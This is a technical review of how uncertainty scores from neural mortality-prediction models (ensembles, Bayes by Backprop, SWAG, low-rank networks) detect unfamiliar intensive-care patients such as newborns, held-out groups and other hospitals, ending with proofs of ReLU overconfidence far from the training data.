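| Rank-1 network | 0.705 ± 0.073 | 0.901 ± 0.010 |
| SWAG | 0.634 ± 0.047 | 0.922 ± 0.001 |
| Single ordinary network | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.922 ± 0.003 |

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) keeps training an ordinary network after it has learned the task, fits a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through, and draws new sets of weights from that distribution. The rank-1 network multiplies ordinary fixed weights by random factors, one for each input and each output of a layer.

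The single network scores exactly 0.500 on every run because it gives only one risk per patient, which makes its mutual information zero for everyone. Every pair of a newborn and an adult is therefore a tie, and ties count as half. The score is not evidence that the network failed to recognise newborns. The area under the precision–recall curve confirms this explanation. When every patient has the same score, that area equals the share of newborns in the mixture, which is 5,357 out of 9,847, or 0.544, the value in the paper's table.

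A single network's predicted risk can still serve as a score. The 2026 studies don't report how well this works for an ordinary network, but Toure and Stephens tried the maximum class probability of the low-rank network's averaged prediction, which gave 0.688. This is a better baseline than 0.500. Measuring disagreement between the samples raised detection to 0.802, which is a gain of 0.114 over 0.688 but 0.302 over 0.500. For an ensemble of five, the gain was smaller, from 0.701 to 0.752 in a single run.

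### Why a higher average is weak evidence

The 2019 paper's main result is a ratio of averages, and a few very high scores can raise an average. Suppose five adults have uncertainty scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with a mean of 40, and five newborns have scores of 10, 15, 25, 35 and 315. The newborns' mean is 80, twice the adults', but the newborn has the higher score in only 8 of the 25 newborn-adult pairs, so the detection AUROC is 0.32, worse than guessing. If the newborns instead score 45, 55, 65, 65 and 70, their mean is only 1.5 times the adults', but the newborn has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.88.

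The ratio also depends on whether uncertainty is measured as a standard deviation or a variance. If every newborn had a standard deviation of 0.2 and every adult 0.1, the ratio would be 2 in standard deviations and 4 in variances, but the AUROC would be the same. A 230% rise in variance would usually be a much smaller rise in standard deviation.

Real results show the same mismatch between the two measures:

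| Network and score | Newborn mean ÷ adult mean | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop (2019), variance | about 3.3 | 0.759 |
| Ensemble of five, variance | 2.72 | 0.750 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 2.32 | 0.752 |
| Low-rank network, variance | 1.71 | 0.778 |
| Low-rank network, mutual information | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| SWAG, mutual information | 1.60 | 0.634 |

The low-rank network and SWAG have almost the same ratio, but one detects newborns fairly well and the other poorly. The 2019 network has twice the low-rank network's ratio but a lower AUROC. That comparison is only suggestive because the 2019 network used different data and features. But the two low-rank rows come from the same networks and patients, and there variance has the larger ratio while mutual information has the better AUROC.

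Toure and Stephens explain the low-rank result by the shape of the distributions. Most variances are close to zero for newborns and adults alike, and both groups have a long tail of high values. Patients with a risk near 50% tend to have a high variance whichever group they belong to. The newborns' tail is heavier, which raises their mean, but most of the two distributions still overlap. To show how overlap matters, they use an approximation for scores whose logarithms are normally distributed:

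AUROC ≈ Φ[(*m*ₙ − *m*ₐ) / √(*s*ₙ² + *s*ₐ²)]

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-scores, the subscripts stand for newborns and adults, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The difference between the means matters only relative to the spread within the groups.

In the formula, an AUROC of 0.802 corresponds to a value of 0.85 inside the brackets, or a gap of 1.2 standard deviations if both groups have the same spread. Under those assumptions, a threshold that flagged 10% of the adults would also flag about 47% of the newborns.

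Toure and Stephens obtained their highest figure, 0.815, with a score they devised. For each outcome, it divides the variance by the average predicted probability, and it then adds up the results. It beat mutual information by 0.013, which is less than its spread between seeds, 0.017. On the ensemble, the two scores were practically equal, at 0.753 and 0.752.

### The risks that newborns received

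Only 1.1% of the newborn admissions ended in death, so a good model would have given nearly all of these babies a low risk. Toure and Stephens write that the network predicted a near-zero risk for newborns, but the averages they report show that it can't have done so for most of them.

In the averaged predictions, the probability of the less likely outcome had a mean of 0.315 for newborns and 0.254 for adults. A patient's predicted risk of death can't be lower than this probability, so the newborns' average predicted risk was at least 31.5%. Part of the excess comes from the extra weight on deaths in training, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by 11.9 and turns a true risk of 1.1% into a predicted risk of 11.7%. The rest must come from the network applying what it learned from adults to babies.

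The predicted risks for these patients were badly wrong, so a warning would have been justified. But judging by the figures, the network's predictions for newborns seem to have been uncertain partly because many of them were closer to 50%.

### Detection, prediction and chance

The ensemble predicted adult deaths best. It put about 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10.5% for the low-rank network. A hospital that chose the low-rank network for its warnings would get worse predictions for its ordinary patients.

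The predicted probabilities are also poor. The average cross-entropy loss on adults was 0.433 for the low-rank network and 0.300 for the ensemble. Giving every patient the same risk of 8.6%, the death rate in the test set, would have produced a lower loss of 0.293. Both models rank patients by risk far better than a constant prediction would, but weighting deaths more heavily in training inflates the predicted risks, which would need recalibrating before a doctor could read them as probabilities.

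Part of this trade-off comes from how the researcher balances fit to the data against distance from the prior in Bayes by Backprop. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that more weight on the prior generally improves detection but can worsen predictions on familiar patients. With too little weight on the prior, the spreads shrink until all samples give the same prediction for any given patient. A hospital that wants to flag unknown kinds of patients has no examples of them to use in tuning this balance.

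The differences in detection are also less certain than the order of the table suggests. The low-rank network leads full Bayes by Backprop by 0.032, but with five runs each and these spreads, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024, so the lead could easily be chance. Its lead over the ensemble, 0.064, is a little over two standard errors, and its lead over SWAG, 0.168, is more than seven and surely real. Toure and Stephens acknowledge that some of the methods' ranges overlap and that more seeds are needed to establish small effects. In their other study, they report the same mean of 0.802 for the low-rank network, but with a spread of 0.004 instead of 0.018, and give no reason for the difference.

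A spread of 0.05 or more also matters in practice, because a hospital would install one trained model and would not get the average performance of five. With a standard deviation of 0.061, one ensemble might detect newborns with an AUROC of 0.80 and another, trained on the same records, with 0.68.

Some features of the comparison also favoured the low-rank network. Its mutual information was calculated from 512 sampled risks per patient, while the ensemble had only five, so the ensemble's estimate was noisier. The authors chose the rank of 15 after short trial runs in which they plotted newborn detection against calibration, so the newborn data seem to have influenced the choice of network later tested on them. In those trials, the chosen rank reached an AUROC of only about 0.72. Starting the same network from an ordinary network's trained weights gave 0.713, so the good result depends on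 training details as well as the low-rank design.

The ensemble detected out-of-domain data better than the low-rank network in the paper's two main tests outside medicine. When the networks were trained to forecast air pollution in Beijing and then given data from Guangzhou, the ensemble had a detection AUROC of 0.730 and the low-rank network 0.710. When they were trained to classify film reviews and then given news articles, the AUROCs were 0.657 and 0.640. The low-rank network is a reasonable candidate for further testing, but ranking first on the newborns is weak evidence that it would also rank first on other patients.

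### Newborns as a test group

Newborns are probably the easiest group in MIMIC-III to tell apart from adults. Their heart and breathing rates are higher and their blood pressure is much lower, so they differ from adults on several inputs at once. An adult from another hospital, or with a disease absent from the training data, may differ from the training patients in only a few measurements.

Nobody needs an uncertainty score to identify newborns, because hospitals usually treat sick newborns in separate units and the record contains the date of birth. A simple rule that refuses to make predictions for anyone under 18 would separate newborns from adults perfectly, with a detection AUROC of 1. In all these experiments, the networks did not have the patient's age, which would have made the task trivial.

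Replacing the age was still the right choice, because otherwise the test would mostly have measured whether a network reacts to an age of zero. But it's unclear whether the replacement makes newborns harder or easier to detect. It hides the most obvious difference, but it also pairs an adult's age with a baby's vital signs, which no real patient has, and that may itself make the samples disagree.

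The test is most useful for ruling methods out. A score that can't separate newborns from adults is unlikely to detect subtler differences, so SWAG's 0.634 is a poor result. A result of 0.8 passes an easy test, but a hospital would need to know how the same network performs on adults whose records are much more like its training data.

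## Tests on realistic patient groups and on other hospitals

In 2020, two studies tested uncertainty scores on adults, whose records were much closer to the training data than newborns' records are. Meijerink and colleagues held out patients by diagnosis, ethnic group, sex and type of admission. Ulmer and colleagues then repeated the tests with more methods and a second database. Both studies came from Pacmed, the company behind the 2019 newborn result, and Giovanni Cinà co-wrote all three papers, so neither study was an independent test of the company's proposal.

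Both used the standard cohort of 21,139 MIMIC-III stays, which had a mortality rate of 13.23%. For each patient group, such as patients with epilepsy, they trained a new model without those patients, then measured how well its uncertainty scores separated them from ordinary test patients.

### Ranking errors and flagging groups

Meijerink and colleagues compared four methods. Three of them predict mortality:

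- an ensemble of five networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units
- MC dropout with 100 passes per patient
- a bootstrapped ensemble of five logistic regressions

For these three methods, the uncertainty score was predictive entropy. The fourth, a variational autoencoder, does not use mortality, and its score was its error in reconstructing the patient's data.

The researchers first checked whether the uncertain predictions were worse. They ranked ordinary test patients by uncertainty, left out the most uncertain, and recalculated the mortality AUROC for the rest. They wanted it to rise, but it fell for every method. Most patients survive, so the models were most confident about survivors, and the remaining patients included very few deaths to tell apart from them.

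The team then weighted deaths more heavily in training, so that deaths and survivals had equal total weight. With this weighting, the AUROC rose as the team removed patients with uncertain predictions. It rose more for the ensemble than for a single network, although the two did about equally well on the full test set. The results were very similar on records of bank customers, where the task was to predict who would leave the bank.

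The ensemble ranked errors better, but the practical gain was modest. The authors doubt that anyone would want to discard more than 20% of predictions, and at that level the ensemble performed only slightly better than a single network. After recalibration on separate patients to correct for the extra weight on deaths, predicted and observed death rates differed by about two percentage points on average.

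The ensemble was much worse at flagging the 13 held-out groups, which ranged from 319 patients with pancreatic disorders to 18,299 emergency or urgent admissions. For most groups, all three mortality models had a detection AUROC close to 0.5. The autoencoder stayed above 0.5 for every group, but it was no better than the mortality models for new diagnoses. The mortality models detected emergency admissions most clearly. Elective (planned) admissions received lower uncertainty than the ordinary test patients.

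Every patient in the cohort was either an emergency or an elective admission, so when the researchers held out one group, the other supplied the familiar patients. A score that measured unfamiliarity should exceed 0.5 in both experiments, whereas a score that mainly followed how ill the patients were would exceed 0.5 in one and fall below it in the other. The score exceeded 0.5 when emergency patients were held out and fell below it when elective patients were. Of the emergency patients, 14.8% died, compared with 3.4% of the elective patients. The apparent success with emergency admissions may therefore have little to do with their absence from the training data.

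Meijerink and colleagues partly defend the ensemble because it tended to be more uncertain about groups for which it predicted deaths less well, which they consider probably more important than detecting every group. A model trained without elective patients was confident in its predictions for them, but it also ranked their risks very well, so a missing warning would have done little harm. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on 13 overlapping groups, and the result for its clearest example, emergency admissions, was different in the second study.

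### How different the held-out groups were

Ulmer and colleagues added 38,072 stays from eICU and described each patient by 588 features. They tested an ordinary network, a recalibrated version of it, logistic regression, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and three kinds of ensemble. They tried standard deviation and mutual information as scores as well as entropy, so the choice of entropy alone can't explain a failure in this study.

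Medical professionals helped them choose the groups. To check that each group really differed from the remaining training patients, they applied Welch's *t*-test to one feature at a time:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*, *s* and *n* are the mean, standard deviation and number of patients in each group. The test does not assume that the two groups have the same spread. They counted a feature as different if a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and reported the share of features that differed.

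The table combines this share with the group sizes and death rates from Meijerink and colleagues, who used the same MIMIC-III stays. The last column gives the recalibrated network's mortality AUROC on the group left out of its training.

| Held-out group (MIMIC-III) | Stays | Died | Features that differ | Mortality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 18,299 | 14.8% | 59% | 0.74 |
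| Elective admissions | 2,840 | 3.4% | 64% | 0.88 |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Hypertension with complications | 2,274 | 15.1% | 51% | 0.81 |
| Thyroid disorders | 1,729 | 13.5% | 39% | 0.81 |
| Black patients | 2,016 | 9.2% | 51% | 0.85 |
| White patients | 15,043 | 12.9% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Men | 11,629 | 13.0% | 30% | 0.85 |

No method reliably detected any of these groups except, again, the newborns, who differed from the training patients in 70% of the features. Detection was close to guessing for most of the other groups and much worse than guessing for some, including elective admissions.

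Individual patients can be hard to recognise even when a high share of features differ between the groups. The test compares two averages, and with thousands of patients it can detect very small differences. In eICU, about 17% of the stays, or some 6,500, are elective admissions. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a gap of 0.035 between the averages is enough for a significant result. Ranking patients by that feature would give a detection AUROC of only 0.51. Small differences in many features could add up, but the 588 features are all summaries of the same 14 variables and overlap heavily.

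The share of features that differ also depends on the size of the group. Only about 450 eICU stays involved hypertension with complications, so a feature had to differ by about 0.12 standard deviations to count. This may partly explain why only 39% of features differed for this group, compared with 81% for elective admissions in the same database. The share for elective admissions was higher than for newborns in MIMIC-III, yet Ulmer and colleagues' plot showed the elective patients scattered among everyone else.

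One way to estimate how well any method could have done would be to train a classifier to tell the two groups' records apart. If that classifier reached only 0.6, then 0.55 would be a respectable result for an uncertainty score. Neither 2020 study reports such a comparison, so the near-chance results could mean either that the scores miss real differences or that there is little difference to find.

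### Emergency admissions

The most worrying result in Ulmer and colleagues concerns emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. The scores were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients, and most models had a mortality AUROC between 0.71 and 0.74 on them, compared with about 0.85 on the general population. A doctor would have received clearly worse predictions without any warning. Ulmer and colleagues add that a hospital might not notice the decline until staff had treated a number of such patients, which could take a long time, and the wrong predictions could already have done harm.

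The experiment removes emergency admissions, which are 87% of the cohort, and leaves 2,840 elective stays. Since 70% of the data went into training, the models learned from about 2,000 stays and fewer than 70 deaths. Almost any mortality model would perform worse with so little data, whatever kind of patient was missing. In eICU, where only 2.8% of the stays count as emergency or urgent, a network trained without them still reached an AUROC of 0.82.

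Emergency patients may also be harder to rank. In the table above, the groups with the lowest mortality AUROC, emergency admissions and renal failure, also have high death rates, while elective patients have the lowest death rate and the highest AUROC. To separate this explanation from the effect of excluding emergency patients from training, one would compare a model trained without them with one trained on everybody, testing both on the same emergency patients. The paper instead compares the emergency figure with those for other patients. Whatever caused the poor predictions, the lack of a warning is still a failure, because the uncertainty score was supposed to show that the model had never seen patients of this kind.

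Meijerink and colleagues found this group the easiest to detect, while Ulmer and colleagues found it barely detectable, even though both studies used the same patients from the same hospital. One possible cause is the extra weight on deaths, which Meijerink and colleagues used in their detection tests and Ulmer and colleagues do not mention in their later study. Weighting changes which patients have a predicted risk near 50%, and therefore which ones have high entropy. Meijerink and colleagues also used three more clinical variables and larger networks. Nobody has isolated the cause, and a result that changes with such choices is a weak basis for a warning system.

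Newborns were the only group that the scores would have flagged, and the warning would have been justified. Apart from Bayes by Backprop, the models trained on adults had mortality AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.47 on newborns. This is worse than chance, and it means that babies who survived often received higher predicted risks than babies who died.

### From one database to the other

Ulmer and colleagues also treated a whole database as unfamiliar. They trained models on MIMIC-III and computed uncertainty scores for eICU patients, then swapped the databases. When they drew all patients on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that places patients with similar data close together, the two databases hardly overlapped. Every patient from the other database was therefore far from the training data, at least on this map. Yet the models predicted deaths there very well:

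| Model | Trained on MIMIC-III, tested on MIMIC-III | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-III | Trained on eICU, tested on eICU | Trained on MIMIC-III, tested on eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.842 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.847 | 0.87 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.91 | 0.832 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.84 | 0.823 | 0.86 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.628 | 0.66 | 0.611 | 0.67 |

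Every model did better on each dataset, MIMIC-III and eICU, when it had been trained on the other. eICU's larger training set could explain the better results on MIMIC-III but not those on eICU, and the paper gives no explanation. The exact values therefore deserve some caution, but there is no sign that performance collapses on the other dataset.

The predictions carry over even though the data are so different, and much of that difference probably comes from how the hospitals keep their records. One in six of the 588 features is a count of measurements, so a hospital that stores a heart rate every few minutes will produce very different data from one where a nurse enters it every hour, even if the patients' heart rates are the same. The blood pressures don't quite match either. For eICU, Ulmer and colleagues used the variables for invasive pressure, which comes from a catheter in an artery,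 so patients without a catheter would have had the average filled in.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) lists similar reasons why intensive care databases from three continents differ. The hospitals use different equipment and software to store measurements, and they vary in how often they order laboratory tests and how readily they prescribe some drugs. The databases also cover different groups of patients. For example, one Chinese database includes only people with a suspected infection. Some of these differences affect how ill the patients are, while others affect only the recorded data.

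The uncertainty scores performed inconsistently when the database changed. With models trained on MIMIC-III, Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble were notably good at detecting eICU patients, and the bootstrapped ensemble and MC dropout improved slightly. None of them repeated this when trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-III. Ulmer and colleagues think the successes depended on peculiarities of the training data and on the weights each model happened to learn. The difference could also arise because MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital, while eICU covers many and may be varied enough that patients from one more hospital don't stand out. Ulmer and colleagues' explanation seems safer, since Bayes by Backprop had hardly learned to predict mortality in either database.

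A warning may not have been right here. If a hospital installed a model from elsewhere with a perfect detector of patients from outside the original hospital, the detector would flag every patient, even though the model ranked them as well as it did in the original hospital. Doctors would soon ignore it. Comparing the two hospitals' data once before installation would reveal the same difference. However, the study reports only the AUROC after the change of database, so the predicted risks could still have been badly calibrated.

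### Why the results of 2019 and 2020 differ

The 2019 paper recommended using uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar patients, but a year later Ulmer and colleagues concluded that almost all such techniques fail. The results conflict less than the conclusions. In both studies, uncertainty techniques detected newborns. The 2020 study found almost no detection of Black patients, which is compatible with the higher average uncertainty reported for them in 2019. The conclusions differ mostly because the 2020 study tested harder groups.

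The number of inputs also changed. The 2019 network fed 25 features into a first layer of 128 units, which gave that layer 3,200 weights. The Bayes by Backprop network that Ulmer and colleagues used on MIMIC-III fed 588 features into a first layer of only 25 units, which gave it 14,700 weights. It had to learn a mean and a spread for each of these weights from fewer than 15,000 stays. The 2026 Bayesian networks in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* and in Toure and Stephens, which predicted adult deaths well, used 44 features.

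The 2020 network's mortality AUROC of 0.628 was an average over runs that varied widely. It scored 0.43 on held-out emergency admissions and 0.36 on held-out men, both worse than chance (0.5). Uncertainty estimates from a network that ranks patients this poorly would have been of little use even if they had detected every held-out group. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its few successes at detection came from underfitting, meaning that the sampled networks disagreed because none of them had learned the task properly.

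The 2020 study is therefore not a fair test of the 2019 paper's method. Its general conclusion is better supported, because it does not depend on that method. The ordinary network, MC dropout and the ensembles all predicted mortality well, and they failed on the same groups.

### Repetitions since 2020

The largest repetition is *Unmasking the Chameleons*, a benchmark by Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), published in a medical informatics journal in 2025. It uses 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital. It compares mortality models built on a plain network, a residual network (which adds shortcuts between layers) and a transformer (which learns how the inputs relate to one another). The table shows the detection AUROC, averaged over five runs, for the simplest uncertainty score, the maximum class probability.

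| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Plain network | Residual network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.134 | 0.195 | 0.661 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.512 | 0.636 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | Other units | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.776 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.534 |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.484 |
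| eICU, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.463 | 0.471 | 0.481 |

The age and ethnicity results are as close to guessing as the 2020 results. They also make it less likely that filling gaps with averages caused the poor results in 2020, because removing patients with missing values did not improve the scores. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note, though, that younger and older adults may overlap too much in these tests.

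Patients from other units were easier to distinguish from those in the cardiovascular unit. Cardiovascular units treat many people after planned heart surgery, whose risk of death is usually low. The difference in uncertainty may reflect how ill the patients were, as with elective and emergency admissions.

In the first row, the plain network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about the eICU patient in about 87% of pairs, so a warning based on its uncertainty would have flagged mainly MIMIC-IV patients. This could be partly because eICU patients in this study died about half as often (6.8% against 12.6%), so their risks were further from 50%. But if that were the whole explanation, swapping the databases should have produced a score far above 0.5, and the score was 0.512. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the variety of hospitals in eICU protects models trained on it from overconfidence.

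The transformer is the main improvement, scoring above 0.5 in both directions, although a detector with an AUROC of 0.661 would still raise many false alarms. It did not help with age or ethnicity. The uncertainty scores in this benchmark come from single networks, so we cannot tell from it whether an ensemble of transformers would do better.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, repeated the eICU age and ethnicity tests with a new detector. It works on the transformer's internal values and compares a trained network with an untrained copy, because unfamiliar patients should activate parts that training left unchanged. The detector scored 0.614 for ethnicity, the best result of any method compared, and 0.505 for age, where no method exceeded 0.51. Although it had the best average across a range of image and medical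 tests, five years of better methods had made little difference to the results for these two groups.

Bayesian methods have meanwhile improved, but not necessarily on the difficult groups. The two 2026 studies with 44 features again tested on newborns. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) trains a Bayesian network to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV from chest X-rays and bedside measurements, and measures uncertainty by predictive entropy. Better inputs may well improve predictions, but entropy still mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

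The newest models are pretrained, meaning they learn from large collections of data before being applied to a particular task. *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data* (Zhou, Zhang and Li, 2026) represents each patient by a range of possible underlying states instead of a single point, so a sparse record leaves more possibilities open. The paper reports better predictions, better calibration and more robustness to missing data. However, a well-calibrated model can still overlook an unfamiliar patient, because calibration describes the average over a whole group.

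Adding a Bayesian component to a pretrained model doesn't always help either. In *Uncertainty-Aware Tabular Prediction*, Ramalingam (2025) modified TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The modified version had an output stage that keeps a probability distribution over the weights. The original TabPFN was better calibrated than the modified version on all three medical datasets.

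Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested detection directly, but on tables from outside intensive care. They gave TabPFN and two similar models rows from people, places or periods absent from the labelled examples, and tested how well the models could identify rows from an unknown class. TabPFN's confidence detected these rows with an average AUROC of 0.566 across 14 tables, and below 0.25 on four of them. In a table of hand gestures, its median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people, 0.51 for new people making known gestures, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture.

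Wu and colleagues count the drop from 0.98 to 0.51 as a false alarm, because the model became less sure about a known gesture when a new person made it. A hospital could still find such a drop useful. In mortality prediction the possible outcomes never change, so a new hospital corresponds to a new person in Wu and colleagues' tests. Whether its patients should trigger a warning depends on how well the model predicts for them, as in the exchange between MIMIC-III and eICU.

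The predictions of pretrained models seem to transfer to other hospitals less well than they did in 2020. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), such models routinely perform substantially worse when they are moved between institutions. The paper recommends adapting a model only for the kinds of patients that both institutions treat. It also warns that a model can do well on every kind of patient at its home hospital and still fail on a kind that only the new hospital has. It says no one knows how much two hospitals' patients must overlap before adapting a model works better than training a new one.

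Recent test designs are better suited to such questions than swapping two databases between training and testing. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) predicts hospital deaths from first-day data in 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals. It assigns whole hospitals to training, model selection, calibration or testing, and repeats this with ten different assignments so that one unusual hospital can't determine the result. It also keeps missing values instead of filling them in. In MIMIC-IV, it holds out each of six care units in turn. The study is about prediction sets, which list the outcomes a model can't rule out, but its design would also suit tests of uncertainty scores. All the eICU hospitals send their data through one telehealth service, so if a score flagged the held-out hospitals, a difference in record systems would be a less likely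 explanation.

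## Why networks grow confident far from their training data

Typing errors and faulty sensors can produce values that no living patient could have, and an uncertainty score should easily flag such records. Ulmer and colleagues checked this in 2020, alongside their tests on patient groups. They picked one of the 588 input features at random, multiplied it by 10 for every patient in the test set, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the corrupted records from the originals. They did this 100 times per model, with a different feature each time, and repeated the procedure with factors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

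As the factor grew, the detection AUROC of most methods fell to well below 0.5, on both eICU and MIMIC-III and with every type of score, whereas that of a useful score would climb towards 1. These methods' predictions became more confident as the values became more extreme. Meijerink and colleagues had run a smaller version of this test, with 30 features and factors of 10 and 1,000.

Two uncertainty methods, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop, were exceptions. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors push the members of an ensemble towards different solutions, so the regions where each is confident overlap less. They again attribute the success of Bayes by Backprop to underfitting, and if they are right, that success is of no use to a hospital.

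A real typing error would change more features than this test did. If a nurse types a heart rate of 900 in the first hour, the error falls into four of the seven time windows (the whole period and its first 10%, 25% and 50%). It distorts the maximum, mean, standard deviation and skew in each of them, corrupting 16 features instead of one.

### Why the risk saturates

The cause lies in the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks. Most of them are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, and this chain is equivalent to a single weighted sum:

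*ℓ*(*x*) = *v*·*x* + *a*

Here *ℓ* is the logit, the number the network converts into a risk in its last step, *v* holds one coefficient for each feature, and *a* is a constant. *v* and *a* change when a unit switches on or off, so the network divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries and applies a different linear formula in each. The last step is the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*ℓ*)), whose curve flattens as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

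Gal and Ghahramani had described the resulting overconfidence informally. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it is almost unavoidable. Take any input *x* and multiply all its values by a growing factor *β*. For almost every *x*, the probability that the network assigns to one of the classes tends to 1. For a mortality model the proof goes as follows:

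1. Every region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of *β* the point *βx* stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region the logit is *β*(*v*·*x*) + *a*, which is a straight line in *β*.
3. Unless *v*·*x* is exactly zero, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity, and the risk goes to 1 or 0.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes the same coefficients. With a single logit, this means *v* can't be all zeros. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition in all its outer regions. The word "almost" excludes only directions in which *v*·*x* is zero.

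Recalibration doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides every logit by the same constant. If the constant is 2, a patient must be about twice as far from the training data to receive the same extreme predicted risk, but the risk still approaches 0 or 1 as that distance grows.

Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. A radial basis function network adds up bell-shaped contributions centred on the training examples, and each contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples the contributions vanish, so every class receives the same probability. A mortality model of this kind would predict a 50% risk for an absurd record, which gives the highest possible predictive entropy.

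Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the ReLU network's overconfidence by changing its training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for any confidence about them. The network could still be confident about images close to the noise, so a stronger version searches around each noise image for the one that gives the highest confidence and penalises the network for that confidence. This version made networks much less confident about noise and about unrelated kinds of photograph, with similar accuracy on the original task. Using the method for a mortality model would require invented patients, and somebody would have to decide what their data look like. Random numbers would be easy to generate but would teach the network little about people with a new disease.

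### A heart rate of 900

Heart rates in the standard MIMIC-III cohort have a mean of 86 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 18 (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024, *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*). If a nurse enters 90 as 900, the recorded value is about 45 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose three models compute the logit as −2 + *bz*, where *z* is the heart rate in standard deviations from the mean. The coefficient *b* is 0.2 in the first model, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. In the last row of the table, the first model's coefficient is −0.2 instead of 0.2.

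| Recorded heart rate | *z* | Three predicted risks | Standard deviation of the logits | Standard deviation of the risks | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 1 | 0.142, 0.154, 0.168 | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.431 |
| 250 | 9.2 | 0.458, 0.679, 0.841 | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.642 |
| 900 | 45 | 0.9991, 0.99999, 1.00000 | 3.7 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| 900, one sign reversed | 45 | 0.00002, 0.99999, 1.00000 | 11.8 | 0.471 | 0.637 |

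At 900 beats a minute the three logits are 7, 11.5 and 16. Their spread is 45 times as large as for the patient with a heart rate of 104, but the sigmoid maps all three to risks close to 1. The standard deviation of the risks is therefore about 25 times smaller than for the ordinary patient. Mutual information also falls, from 0.0004 to 0.0003. Every score therefore ranks the impossible record as less uncertain than the ordinary one, and a test set made up of such pairs would give a detection AUROC of 0.

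The scores don't fall straight away. At 250 beats a minute, the predicted risks are spread around the middle of the scale, and their standard deviation is about 15 times the ordinary patient's. A researcher who tested only moderate errors could therefore overestimate the method.

Reversing the sign of one slope makes the models disagree again. The first model now predicts almost certain survival and the other two almost certain death, so the standard deviation reaches 0.471, the maximum possible for three risks. For the patient with a heart rate of 104, the same three models have a standard deviation of only 0.03. A small difference in slope that barely affects predictions for ordinary patients can therefore produce opposite predictions far from the training data, but only if the slopes have opposite signs.

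### Several networks at once

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a version of Hein and colleagues' theorem for the corruption experiment, in which one feature grows and the others stay fixed. They also extended it to sets of networks. The extension covers ensembles, MC dropout passes and samples from a Bayesian posterior, because the proof doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained.

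The theorem assumes that each feature still affects each class in the outer region where the record ends up, meaning that no network has a zero among its coefficients there. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to hold for most ReLU networks. In an example with artificial data, the assumption failed at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one region. If the assumption holds, maximum class probability, variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows.

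The proof builds on the single-network case. Each of the *K* networks has its own regions. As the feature grows, the record eventually enters a last region of each network and stays there, and every network's risk then flattens out. The slope of the average risk is the average of the *K* slopes, which all shrink to zero, so the average risk flattens too. The four scores depend only on the *K* risks, so they also settle.

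The theorem doesn't give a score's limit, but it is easy to calculate when there are only two outcomes. As a feature grows in the positive direction, a network's risk tends to 1 if its final coefficient for that feature is positive, and to 0 if it is negative. If the risk tends to 1 in a share *m* of the networks, the standard deviation tends to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), and predictive entropy and mutual information both tend to *H*(*m*), the entropy of a risk of *m*. With five networks, all three scores tend to zero if every network's risk has the same limit. A four-to-one split gives a standard deviation of 0.40 and an entropy of 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives 0.49 and 0.67, close to the maximum.

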